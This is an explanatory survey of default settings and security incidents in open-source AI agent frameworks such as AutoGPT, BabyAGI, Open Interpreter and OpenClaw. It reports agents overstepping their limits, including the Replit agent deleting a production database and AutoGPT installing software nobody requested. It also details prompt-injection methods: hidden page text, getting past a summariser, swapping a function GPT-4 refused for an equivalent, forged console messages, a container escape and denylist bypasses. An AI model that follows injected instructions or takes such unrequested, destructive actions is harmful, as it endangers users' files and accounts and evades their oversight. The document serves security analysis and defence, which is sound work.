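# Safety defaults and security incidents in open-source AI agent frameworks, 2023 to 2026

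## What agent frameworks do and which defaults matter

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, editing a file, opening a web page or sending a message. Anyone can read and change an open-source framework's code, and people usually install one on their own computer or a rented server that also holds their files, passwords and accounts. AutoGPT was the first widely used example, in 2023, and OpenClaw, which dates from November 2025, is the largest recent one.

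A default is what the software does before the user changes any settings. Defaults matter more in an agent framework than in a word processor because the user states only a goal and the model works out the steps. Neither the user nor the developer knows beforehand which commands those steps will contain.

### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the framework makes available to the model, for instance to fetch a web page or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

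Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The framework builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, anything it has stored about the user, and the request itself, then sends it to the model. A language model can only produce text, so it requests the page by writing a line that names the fetch tool and gives the page's address. The framework finds that line in the output, fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model may now write the summary, or request another fetch if the article continues on a second page. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a step limit.

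Willison's *How coding agents work* illustrates the same exchange with a weather lookup, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a sixteen-line algorithm. In that version, a chat message or a scheduled job can also start the loop, so it may run while nobody is at the keyboard.

The model only proposes an action, and ordinary code in the framework executes it. That code could instead refuse the action, ask a person first, or run the command in an isolated environment. The framework's developers choose which of these it does by default.

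### Five defaults

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 agent products by their "default stance", meaning what each does before the user configures it. Some are open by default, some closed, and some partly open. The label is useful but coarse, since a framework can refuse unknown users and still let its model run anything. It is better to ask separately what the agent may do, when it asks for approval, where its code runs, who can reach it over the network, and which extensions it loads.

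Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has fairly narrow default permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can read files, edit them and run commands inside the user's working folder, with the network off. For folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, Codex recommends read-only mode. OpenClaw's default permissions are much broader. The July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* warns that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, and message anyone on the chat accounts users connect.

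A confirmation prompt asks a person to approve an action before it runs. In its default mode, Google's Gemini CLI shows one for every tool call, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. The user can approve once, approve always, or reject. Codex shows a prompt when a command needs the network or an edit falls outside the working folder. OpenClaw shows none for commands on the host computer. Its maintainers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assume that one trusted person owns the machine and is the only one giving instructions.

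Some agent frameworks run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers 70 agent projects, 67 of them open source, from a list closed on 23 March 2026. Of these projects, 17 percent ran commands directly on the host without isolation, 45 percent used a separate process, 31 percent used a container, and 7 percent used WebAssembly, which can restrict a program to named capabilities. A separate process usually has the same file permissions as the user, so about six in ten projects did little to keep a bad command from reaching the user's documents.

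Who can reach an OpenClaw agent depends mostly on the gateway, the always-running process that links messaging apps, the model and the host computer. On an ordinary install, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine and requires authentication even there, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code that the owner must approve. One significant exception, listed in the October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security*, is that the container images listen on an exposed address by default. OpenClaw's default exposure therefore depends on how the user installed it.

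The remaining default concerns extensions. OpenClaw's are mainly skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill can include its own programs and that marketplaces already offered more than a million skills. *enclawed* (2026), which proposes a hardened version of OpenClaw, examined the loader for plugins, a related kind of extension, in April and found that it did not verify signatures. Anyone who installs an extension is therefore trusting its author with roughly the access they have given the agent.

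### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as instructions. In the earlier example, the page the user wanted summarized might also contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system reading it to find the user's saved passwords and send them to a certain address. The framework adds the page's full text to the conversation, so the model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction as one stream of text. The model may follow the hidden instruction by writing a tool call, which the framework runs like any other.

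Pirch and colleagues compare the problem to one that operating systems largely solved. Computers hold programs and data in the same memory, and attackers used to insert data that the processor would then execute as code. Operating systems responded by marking regions of memory as data only. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent, and the researchers doubt that one will make models reliably resistant any time soon. They treat the model as wholly untrusted and want the framework's protections to hold even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

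OpenClaw tries to help the model tell the difference. It wraps fetched material in markers that label it as untrusted, and removes character sequences that some models would take for the start of a new speaker's turn. Its maintainers still say that such guidance does not solve the problem. They also say that locking strangers out is not enough, because an email or document that the agent reads can carry the attack even if only the owner can message the agent. A cautious default on network reach therefore does little to prevent these attacks, and protection depends on the other four defaults.

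### What a confirmation prompt and a sandbox each protect against

How well a confirmation prompt protects users depends on their attention and knowledge when it appears. Suppose the injection has worked and the model has proposed a command that uploads a password file. The prompt shows the command and holds it until the user responds. If the user sees what it does and refuses, the command does not run. If it is a long line of unfamiliar code, or the fortieth request of the afternoon, the user may well approve it, and it then runs with whatever rights the agent has. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that people often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them.

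A sandbox runs a command without judging it, and the command fails if it needs a password file or network connection that the sandbox doesn't have. These limits hold even when nobody is supervising the agent. But everything inside the sandbox remains at risk. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that a manipulated agent can still misuse anything within its permitted scope, and advises keeping credentials and private files out of it.

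A sandbox also does little to prevent harm outside it, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs all of OpenClaw in a container. They failed to harvest credentials or overwrite the agent's program files, but they did get the agent to send unauthorised messages.

Codex has separate settings for approval prompts and sandboxing. A user can turn off every prompt and keep a read-only sandbox, which is a reasonable way to leave an agent unattended, or remove both protections with a flag that has the alias "yolo". By default, Codex works inside the sandbox without interruption and prompts the user when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar distinction, describing command approvals as guardrails for the owner's intent and recommending sandboxing and host isolation where a strong boundary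 is necessary. Adding prompts does not by itself limit what a wrongly approved command can destroy.

### Four kinds of evidence

Reports on agent security often mix vulnerabilities, exposed instances, demonstrated attacks and incidents with a victim. These support quite different conclusions.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get past a protection the software is supposed to enforce. GitLab lists one in OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.9. The software built file paths from a session identifier without checking it, so a crafted identifier could lead the gateway to read or write files outside the intended folder. The attacker first had to authenticate to the gateway, which by default accepted only local connections, so a stranger on the internet could not directly exploit the flaw on a standard install.

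Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities by May 2026, five of them critical. The total partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. It also leaves out many problems, because maintainers normally decide what counts as a flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers close prompt injection reports unless the reporter also shows a bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They also treat running commands without approval, the product's most permissive default, as intended behaviour, so the number of open vulnerabilities could fall to zero without that default changing.

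An exposed instance is an installation reachable from the public internet, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Exposure is independent of vulnerability. A laptop running OpenClaw 2026.2.9 has the file-path flaw but is not exposed if it accepts only local connections, while a fully patched container is exposed if it listens on a public address.

In a demonstrated attack, researchers make the software do something harmful under test conditions. Pirch and colleagues installed four agents in virtual machines, tried 16 attacks, and checked at the operating-system level whether the forbidden event occurred. All 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, and seven worked against IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, and several attacks began with a malicious skill already installed or a sender the owner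 had already approved. The results are good evidence of what the design fails to prevent, but they don't show how often such attacks happen outside tests.

An incident is an event that harmed someone. In July 2025, for example, the coding agent of Replit, a commercial platform, deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. No attacker was involved, so neither a vulnerability count nor a scan for exposed instances would have detected it.

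### Why the default counts for more than the setting

A framework can include strong safety controls without enabling them by default. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* labels OpenClaw's safety mechanisms "Enterprise", the same label it gives to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

Few OpenClaw users seem to restrict commands or turn on the sandbox. *AgentWorm* (2026) collected all 104 OpenClaw configuration files that were publicly indexed on GitHub on 27 April 2026. Fourteen belonged to active deployments and 36 were backups of configurations that people had run. None of those 50 restricted which commands the agent could execute, and the paper found none with the sandbox on. People who publish their configuration files are an unusual sample. The paper also may have missed some sandboxed configurations, because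 it looked for a setting called tools.sandbox, while OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation lists its Docker sandbox options under agents.defaults.sandbox. This second problem doesn't affect the figure for command restrictions.

The same survey found gateway authentication in 29 of the 36 backups. *AgentWorm* takes this as a sign that owners cared about security and guarded the wrong boundary. There is a duller explanation, which seems likelier: OpenClaw's setup procedure generates an access token by default. On both points, people mostly kept what the installer gave them. (The active deployments fit less neatly, since only two of the 14 files had authentication configured.)

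*enclawed* argues that "Defaults are policy" and that any upgrade or new plugin can bring back an unsafe option. Its remedy is to delete the unsafe modules from the code. It also concedes that OpenClaw could not accept such constraints and remain a personal assistant that connects to everything. Strict defaults limit what a product can do, so maintainers who reject them are not necessarily careless.

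A framework's defaults are easy to misread from its documentation. OpenClaw's security documentation prints a sample "hardened baseline" that denies all command execution and always asks. Further down, the same page gives the actual default, which allows full execution without asking. Wang and colleagues, who worked from public documentation as of April 2026, recorded OpenClaw's agent layer as denying by default, but the documentation a month later described the opposite for commands on the host. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex is less restrictive than the default. It turns network access on, while a fresh install has it off.

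Readers can also mistake conditional behavior for a default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that, from versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, commands with no configured location run in the sandbox automatically if a runtime environment is present. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, sandboxing is opt-in, and such commands run on the host when sandbox mode is off. Both can be true, but the documentation's account is the one that applies to a fresh install.

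Even a careful security test may not measure a framework's defaults. Pirch and colleagues used recommended settings wherever they could because they think security should not depend on the user's expertise. For Nanobot, a deliberately small framework, they turned on a sandbox that is disabled by default, so their results make Nanobot look safer than a fresh install is. The best evidence for a default is the source code of a named release or a clean installation of it. The next best is an explicit statement in dated documentation. A sample configuration shows only what the maintainers thought users might want to copy.

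## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

By default, AutoGPT asked the user to approve every command, disabled shell commands and limited file access to one folder. These defaults date from spring 2023, when few people had used an agent framework, and were stricter than OpenClaw's three years later. BabyAGI, which appeared within days of AutoGPT, never asked for approval, but its first version could only produce text.

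Toran Bruce Richards, who runs the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT (then called Auto-GPT) to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The program sent the user's goal to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, which broke the goal into steps and chose a command for each.

### AutoGPT's defaults by version

The April 2023 README for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes the approval prompt. Typing "y" approved the proposed command, "y -N" approved N commands in a row, and "n" closed the program. The user could also write feedback to the model. The copy of version 0.2.2 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has the same installation instructions, so the README text probably belongs to that release or one near it.

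The "y -N" option weakened the approval prompt considerably. With "y -5", the user approves five commands when the model has chosen only the first. Earlier runs are little help in predicting the other four. In a reply to AutoGPT's June release announcement, *Auto-GPT v0.4.3*, one user described repeating a task with the same plan document, cleared memory and an empty workspace, yet the agent took different steps each session. The agent could also take steps nobody had requested. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when Varun Mayya asked AutoGPT for some software, it found that his computer lacked Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, then looked up a tutorial and installed it. Shell commands were off in a fresh install, so the installation probably required a changed setting or a Python script.

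AutoGPT's continuous mode, which users turned on with a command-line flag, removed the approval prompt. The developers marked it "NOT recommended" and warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The later user guide repeats the warning word for word and lists an option that stops continuous mode after a set number of steps.

The best-known use of continuous mode was ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave AutoGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity, switched off the approval prompts and published a video of the result. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons and posted a few menacing messages on Twitter. GPT-4 was nowhere near able to achieve those goals, and no harm followed. The episode showed that a warning in the README does not deter a user who wants to see what happens.

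Two settings limited what an approved command could do. In a 2023 copy of AutoGPT's settings file, local shell commands are off and file operations are restricted to a workspace folder. Turning off shell commands did not stop AutoGPT from starting other programs, because it could still write and run Python scripts that could do so. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), a study by the security firm Positive Security, lists the 20 commands that version 0.4.2 offered by default. These let the agent read, write and delete files, search and browse the web, start further agents, and run its own Python scripts. Users had to enable shell commands and file downloads themselves. An earlier edition of the AutoGPT user guide labels the download option "Dangerous".

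Users could extend AutoGPT with plugins. In a warning marked with skulls, the April README told them to review a plugin's code first, since it could run any Python and steal their API keys (the passwords that programs use for paid services). By default, AutoGPT also warned users before loading any plugin they had not named on an allowlist. This made loading a stranger's plugin a deliberate choice, though nobody checked the code for them.

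AutoGPT ran in a terminal and took its instructions from the keyboard. A later version could also serve a web interface, which by default was accessible only from the same computer. An outsider could therefore influence the agent only through something it read.

Later releases added finer controls. The change list in *github Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT v0.3.0* includes a "workspace abstraction", code for handling the folder that file commands could use. According to Significant Gravitas' *Releases*, version 0.4.0 let users who had enabled the shell specify which commands to allow or deny. The next release, 0.4.1, fixed "inverted logic" in the deny setting. Anyone who relied on a denylist in 0.4.0 may therefore have had one that worked backwards, and might not have noticed until a command they had tried to block ran. The approval prompt was still the default in June, and was AutoGPT's strongest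 protection as long as the user read it. Open Interpreter, released later in 2023, also asked before it ran code.

### BabyAGI from text to code

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, shared the idea behind BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March 2023. His repository followed at the start of April, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The script was 140 lines long, including 105 lines of code, according to a copy of the first README on GitHub.

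The user gave the script an objective and a first task, and the script then repeated the same steps indefinitely. It took the first task on its list, sent it to an OpenAI model together with the objective, and stored the answer in Pinecone, a database service that let it look up earlier results. It then called the model a second time to propose new tasks based on that answer, and a third time to put the list in order. If the objective was to organise a conference, the script could write a budget, a list of speakers and a draft invitation. It could not send the invitation, because it had no tools for email, files, web pages or commands.

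BabyAGI ran without requiring approval, and that version did little that anyone would need to approve. It barely counts as an agent framework by the definition used here, since nearly every action was another call to the model. Its README warned only of high API usage, which was sensible because the program made paid requests in an endless loop. Nakajima had thought about safety to some extent. Lifeboat Foundation's *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* preserves the abstract of his March write-up, which GPT-4 wrote from the code and which lists a "security/safety agent" among possible future improvements.

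Other developers gave BabyAGI's loop tools. A directory kept by E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI-generated code, describes a BabyAGI variant that runs shell commands. The variant installed a development kit in a Linux container and used it to build and launch an app. The description warns that the agent may break its environment and tells users to run it in a virtual environment.

Nakajima had released seven iterations of BabyAGI by the time of Every's interview *Building AI That Builds Itself*, which took place after the release of BabyAGI 2o. He archived the original in September 2024. Its replacement, also called BabyAGI, is a framework for storing and running functions, with draft features in which a model writes new functions for a task. In the PyPI README for version 0.1.4, he warns that these draft features are experimental and need caution.

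The same README includes a sample program that starts a web dashboard for managing functions and secret keys. The dashboard has no login step and listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network connection the computer has. The sample then gives the address as "localhost", which looks like a private address on the same machine. This may not matter much on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented server with no firewall, a stranger could reach the page. The sample is not strictly a default, but it is the first code in the quick-start instructions, and a newcomer will probably paste it unchanged.

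BabyAGI 2o, the simplest of the later versions, runs model-written code without approval. *BabyAGI 2o* (Nakajima, 2024) describes an agent that builds its own tools as it works. The agent starts with three functions, which create a tool from Python code, install a package, and mark the task as complete. The first runs whatever code the model supplies inside the program's own process, with all the user's file permissions. The standing instructions tell the model not to ask the user for input unless absolutely necessary. They also name every API key the program finds in the user's environment, so the model can write code that uses them. The loop stops after 50 rounds.

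Nakajima's warning for 2o is much stronger than the one from 2023. He asks people to run it "in a safe environment" because it installs software and executes model output, and he does his own testing on Replit, an online coding service. But the program starts just as readily on an ordinary laptop. The README also recommends a Python virtual environment, which keeps different projects' packages separate but doesn't confine the code. The defaults are considerably riskier than those of the first script, because the agent can now run code and still doesn't ask for approval.

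BabyAGI has no known CVE entry and no documented security incident, but this is weak evidence that it was safe. The original could do little harm, so its record is no guide to the safety of later versions. Nakajima said he worked on the newer framework alone, on nights and weekends, and projects that small attract few security researchers. 2o runs unapproved code by design, as OpenClaw does, so this would not count as a vulnerability. Someone who ignored the warning and lost files in an experiment would also have little reason to report it.

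### How a web page got AutoGPT to run code

AutoGPT read web pages and ran code in the same loop, which exposed it to prompt injection. VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* describes an attack that only requires hosting a website the agent will find. Positive Security's researchers built a working version of this attack between 7 and 14 June 2023.

In a demonstration, a user asks AutoGPT to summarise a web page that an attacker controls. The page contains instructions for the agent in zero-size text, so a human visitor sees only unrelated content.

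A separate model call summarised the page's text before it reached the main model, which chose the commands. This was probably a way to fit long pages into the model's limited input, but it also hindered attackers, because exact instructions rarely survived a summary. The researchers found two ways round it. AutoGPT attached the first five links on a page to the summary word for word, so text inside a link reached the main model intact. The summariser was also a language model and vulnerable to injection, so the researchers wrote a second injection that led it to repeat a passage exactly instead of condensing it.

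GPT-4's own judgement did little to prevent the attack either. The researchers first tried cover stories, such as a claim that the page was encoded and that a script would decode it. These made the attack less reliable because the model tended to ignore the supplied script and write its own decoder. Plain instructions that named AutoGPT's own commands worked better. The researchers didn't need to tell the model to run their script, because once it had saved a Python file, it almost always chose to run that file next.

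When the script used a Python function notorious for running downloaded code, GPT-4 sometimes rewrote it to print the code instead. This stopped after the researchers replaced the function with an equivalent method. They concluded that the model had absorbed many warnings about one function but had little grasp of the danger. After about a day of refinement, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, though Positive Security does not give the number of trials. The figure also assumes that the user approves the commands, so it measures only how reliably the page steered the model.

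AutoGPT still needed the user's approval to run commands. In the demonstration, the user trusted the agent's three-step plan and approved several commands in advance with "y -N". But the framework did not check later commands against the plan, and after reading the hostile page, the model dropped the plan and used the approvals to run the attacker's commands. Tasks that seemed to need no web access were also at risk, because AutoGPT tended to run a web search whenever it hit an error.

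A user who approved one command at a time would have seen the script before it ran, but Positive Security points out that this design made the user responsible for reviewing every action thoroughly. The study did not test how often users do so, and researchers measured habitual approval only later.

AutoGPT used colour to mark its own system messages in the terminal, and it printed the model's stated reasoning in the same window. The researchers found that the model could be led to include control codes in that reasoning, which the terminal then executed. In principle, an attacker could have forged a system message telling the user to approve the next few commands, though the researchers only managed to turn some text green. The result was modest, but the flaw was real, because the model could alter the display that even careful users relied on to review its actions.

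The harm an approved script could do depended on how the user had installed AutoGPT. When AutoGPT ran directly on the computer, it ran model-written scripts in a clean container using Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolation. Scripts there could not access the user's other files or the OpenAI API key. When AutoGPT itself ran in Docker, scripts ran in the same container as the agent, so people who chose Docker for safety had less separation between the agent and the code it wrote.

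The container's isolation from the host was also faulty for people who built it from the project's repository. A configuration file, docker-compose.yml, tells Docker which host folders the container may use and what privileges it has. AutoGPT's version shared the entire project folder, including the configuration file. Malicious code in the container could rewrite the file to give the container full control of the host, then shut AutoGPT down. The change took effect when the user started AutoGPT again. Positive Security noted that the official instructions of June 2023 described a different procedure, but thought some users, especially developers, probably worked this way. That seems right, since the April README had offered a docker-compose command as an alternative.

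The direct installation also became vulnerable to an escape on 19 June, when version 0.4.1 introduced a command that saved a Python script and ran it in one step. The command did not properly check the file name, so a crafted name could place the script outside the workspace, a flaw known as path traversal. An attacker could use this to overwrite AutoGPT's own program files and gain the user's full rights on the host at the next start. The older file-writing commands were still restricted to the workspace, but the developers had not applied that restriction to the new command.

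The researchers also found that an attacker could bypass AutoGPT's lists of allowed and denied shell commands. AutoGPT passed the model's whole line to the shell, and a shell line can contain several commands, so a user who allowed only one harmless command had in effect allowed anything an attacker added after it. Stricter checking would have been hard because AutoGPT relied on full shell syntax for legitimate work. Positive Security advised against relying on the lists to stop an attacker, though they might discourage the model from accidentally using certain commands. Shell access and the lists were both off by default.

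| Weakness | Identifier in 2023 | Affected versions | Fix merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leading to code execution | none | all, if the user approves | none |
| Forged console messages | CVE-2023-37275 | before 0.4.3 | 27 June |
| Shell command lists easy to bypass | none | all, if the user enables the shell | none |
| Escape through docker-compose.yml | CVE-2023-37273 | before 0.4.3, if built from the repository | 26 June |
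| Path traversal in the new Python command | CVE-2023-37274 | 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, if run directly on the host | 21 June |

Sources disagree on which versions had the path traversal flaw. Positive Security's overview starts the range at 0.4.0, and OSV's record *CVE-2023-37274* lists every version before 0.4.3 as affected. But the release notes list the new command in 0.4.1, which supports the narrower range given at the start of Positive Security's study.

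### The response from 14 June to 10 July

Positive Security reported the code execution, the container escape and the console flaw on 14 June, through AutoGPT's general contact form and an email to its founder. The team confirmed receipt the same day. Five days later it released versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2. Neither fixed the reported problems, and 0.4.1 introduced the path traversal flaw. AutoGPT's *Tags*, a mirror of the project's release dates, also dates both releases to 19 June.

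On 20 June the researchers reported the new flaw. The project opened a security channel on its Discord server the same day, and the researchers used it to tell the maintainers about the problem with the shell lists. The maintainers merged a fix for the path traversal within a day and fixes for the other two numbered flaws within a week, and released version 0.4.3 on 28 June. Two weeks from first report to patched release is respectable for a volunteer project with more than 300 contributors and no earlier security channel that the researchers could find.

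The maintainers did less well at informing users. They introduced 0.4.3 as a maintenance release and highlighted better summaries, more accurate cost estimates and a friendlier request for the API key. The security fixes are in the full change list under titles such as "Fix up Python execution commands", which do not indicate that an attacker could have taken over the host. Projects normally withhold details until a patch is available, but Positive Security published the whole attack on 29 June, one day after the patch, and the project did not publish its advisories until 10 July. For eleven days, anyone could read how the attack worked, while users who followed only the official notices had no particular reason to upgrade.

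The repairs stopped the container from rewriting its own configuration, removed control codes from the model's printed thoughts, and brought the new command under the path check. Version 0.4.5, released on 17 July, moved path checking into one shared piece of code, so the author of a new command is less likely to forget it. The defaults that had let the attack begin did not change. A hostile page could still steer the model, and "y -N" still approved commands that nobody had seen.

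Positive Security saw no reliable way to prevent the injection itself. In April 2023, Willison had proposed using two models, one that reads untrusted text but has no tools and another that has tools but never sees that text. The researchers argued that AutoGPT could not adopt this design because the program depended on the result of one command influencing the next. OSV's record for the path traversal flaw lists a virtual machine as a workaround. The April README had already recommended one for tasks with high security needs, but users had to set it up themselves.

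### AutoGPT Classic and the Platform

The original program continued to receive releases for a while, including version 0.5.0 on 14 December 2023. Its main defaults did not change. A preview of the AutoGPT documentation still lists local shell commands as off by default, and a copy of the settings page stored in July 2026 lists the workspace restriction as on by default.

The weakness of the shell lists also persisted. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-257* (2026) describes a way to bypass the denylist in version 0.5.1 and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. OSV published the record in June 2026, but the flaw is older, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Agpt package* lists it under 2024. The score assumes that an attacker needs no account and no action from the user, but on a fresh install the user would have had to enable shell commands and then approve the malicious one. The rating is fair for someone who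 had turned on both the shell and continuous mode and trusted the denylist to protect them, which Positive Security had advised against.

The developers moved the original program into a folder named "classic" when they reorganised the repository on 20 September 2024, according to the dates in a mirror of AutoGPT. The README describes AutoGPT Classic as an experiment that has concluded its initial research phase. The developers no longer support it or update its dependencies, and they recommend using the code only for education. Anyone who installs Classic today gets the careful defaults of 2023 along with any flaws researchers have since found in its dependencies.

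The README for the replacement, the AutoGPT Platform, describes a service for creating and managing "continuous AI agents" that automate workflows. People can run it on their own server or use a hosted version. Users build an agent by connecting blocks in a graph, where each block performs one kind of step. Several people can have accounts on the same installation. Classic mainly had to protect its owner from the model's mistakes and from hostile text, whereas the Platform must also protect its server and prevent users from harming one another.

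The Platform included a development tool called BlockInstallationBlock, which writes Python code to the server and runs it. The developers had marked the block as disabled, but the server did not check that mark when a user asked to run a block directly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24780*, any logged-in user could therefore run code on the server. The flaw was more serious on self-hosted installations with default settings, where sign-up was open and any attacker who could reach the server could register. GitLab lists the advisory, dated 29 January 2026, and version 0.6.44 of the Platform fixes the flaw.

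The fix covered only one route. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26020*, a user could still place the disabled block inside a graph, because the graph validation code did not check the mark either. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.6.48, and VulDB's *Significant-Gravitas AutoGPT up to 0.6.47 improper authorization* (2026) dates the advisory to 12 February, two weeks after the earlier one. As with the Python command in 2023, the developers had a sound restriction but did not enforce it everywhere it should have applied. Leaving the block out of production copies would have closed both routes.

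Most of the Platform's other advisories concern common web application flaws, and none of the four described here depends on fooling a language model. Up to version 0.6.15, a logged-in user could read the results of other people's agents, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53944*. OSV's *CVE-2026-56663* reports that before 0.6.52, a user could make the server send requests to private services on its own network. The tracker vuln.today lists two more recent flaws: a sign-up link that could run an attacker's script in the victim's browser, fixed in 0.6.62, and a way to fill the server's disk, fixed in 0.6.63.

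By June 2026 the aggregator page *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* listed 29 CVE records since 2023, 20 of them with a public exploit. None was in the catalogue that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps of flaws attackers are known to have used. A separate page, *agpt autogpt classic Vulnerabilities*, lists eight records for Classic, also with none in CISA's catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and an API key leaked from a hobby project would rarely produce such evidence, so a few unreported victims are quite possible. The Platform also exposes far more code to a network than a terminal program does, which raises the total regardless of its defaults. The default for who can reach the agent did become looser. Classic took instructions from the person at the keyboard, while a self-hosted Platform, at least as of January 2026, gave an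 account to anyone who could open its sign-up page.

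## Open Interpreter, 2023 to 2026

Open Interpreter ran model-written code directly on the user's computer, but by default it asked for approval before running each block. Terminal Trove's *Nanocoder vs. Open Interpreter* dates the first release to 14 July 2023, about three months after AutoGPT's. In 2026 the project replaced the original Python program with one derived from OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox.

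### Approval for each block of code

In the Python version, the user types a request in a terminal, such as finding the largest files in a folder. The model writes a block of Python, JavaScript or shell code. Open Interpreter displays the block and waits for a yes or no. If the user agrees, the code runs, and the model uses its output to write an answer or another block. Open Interpreter's README documented this prompt. Willison (2024) reports in *open-interpreter* that in November 2024 the program asked for his permission before executing code directly on his computer.

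AutoGPT also asked before each command, but it confined file commands to one folder and disabled shell commands by default. Open Interpreter had neither limit. Once approved, a block of code could read, change or delete anything the user's account could, and send data over the network.

Open Interpreter's approval prompt was somewhat better than AutoGPT's. Each approval covered one code block, which the user could read in full, though a block could be a long script. AutoGPT's "y -N" option also approved commands the model had not yet chosen.

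The `--auto-run` flag removed the approval prompt for every code block. In *Open Interpreter — Enhanced*, a modified copy of version 0.4.3, the developer thehighnotes complains that this setting "is all-or-nothing" and adds selective approval. In the original, users could not turn off prompts for harmless directory listings without also turning them off for deletions.

### Safe mode and Docker

Safe mode added a code scanner, semgrep, which searches source code for known patterns of security flaws. Users had to install it separately. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* lists three settings: "off", the default; "ask", which offers to scan the code; and "auto", which scans it without asking. Safe mode also disables auto-run, so a person still has to approve the code. The documentation does not describe a bad scan result blocking anything.

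This kind of scan probably catches few of the accidents that users had most reason to fear. Semgrep can detect security flaws such as a web form that passes untrusted input to a database, which is useful in code that someone plans to keep. But a one-line script can delete the wrong folder without containing a flaw of that kind.

The documentation also suggests guarddog, a tool that checks Python and JavaScript packages before installation. Users add an instruction in capital letters telling the model to scan every package first. Nothing else enforces the scan, so it happens only if the model follows the instruction. The developers labelled safe mode experimental and offered no guarantee of security.

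Docker support arrived later and was also experimental. The project's release notes list it with a fivefold improvement in launch speed, which the changelog dates to 10 March 2024. The developers wrote that they were working to make Docker a core feature, and they also offered a hosted alternative that ran Python on E2B's servers. *Open Interpreter Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that the sandbox was still optional in version 0.4.2, released in October 2024. So on a fresh install, the approval prompt was the software's only control over the model's access to the user's files.

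### The model as a safeguard

Open Interpreter's safety documentation, added in the same release as Docker support, also calls the model's alignment one of the "primary" safety mechanisms. Alignment here means training the model to refuse harmful actions. The developers give the example of GPT-4 refusing to run `rm -rf /`, a shell command to delete everything on the disk. They say local models such as Mistral have "little or no alignment", so the other safety measures matter more with those models.

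The argument has some merit, because a model that refuses to write a catastrophic command protects even a user who approves everything without looking. But `rm -rf /` is about the easiest case, since the command is notorious and would be destructive on almost any computer. Deleting a folder called "old" might be harmless on one machine and ruinous on another, and even a model meant to avoid harm may lack the information to tell which.

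Alignment is also a weak defence against prompt injection. In Positive Security's 2023 attack on AutoGPT, GPT-4 sometimes refused to use a Python function known to be dangerous but accepted an equivalent. Adversa AI cites ARPIbench, a benchmark built on Open Interpreter, in which injected text led to the theft of files in at least 41 percent of cases. Adversa's summary does not name the models tested or explain how the test handled approval, so the figure is a poor guide to a careful user's risk. It does suggest that training a model is no substitute for limiting what its code can access.

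Open Interpreter users could choose a local model with one flag, `--local`, but safe mode and Docker stayed off unless they enabled them separately. Someone who switched from GPT-4 to a local model, perhaps to keep documents private, lost much of a safeguard the developers called primary, and the default settings did not replace it.

### Server mode and Adversa's findings

Open Interpreter could also run as a server, so that other programs could send it requests. Server mode was off unless the user started it. With auto-run disabled, the server paused after the model wrote a block of code and waited for the connected program to send "go", according to Open Interpreter's *Server Usage Guide*. That program could show the code to a person first or send "go" every time.

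A connected program could also turn approval off by sending a request that sets `auto_run` to true, which is the guide's example of changing the server's settings. The guide describes no login for such requests. According to the guide, the endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface ignores the API key a client supplies.

Most of the guide's examples use a localhost address, but one for advanced users listens on 0.0.0.0, as the BabyAGI dashboard sample did. A developer who copied the advanced example to a rented server without adding a firewall or authentication could have let strangers run code there.

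The server also sends a safety review that flags irreversible actions. The sample review warns about file deletion and advises checking carefully "before proceeding", but according to the guide, the review arrives after the code has run. If that order is right, the warning comes too late to prevent the deletion.

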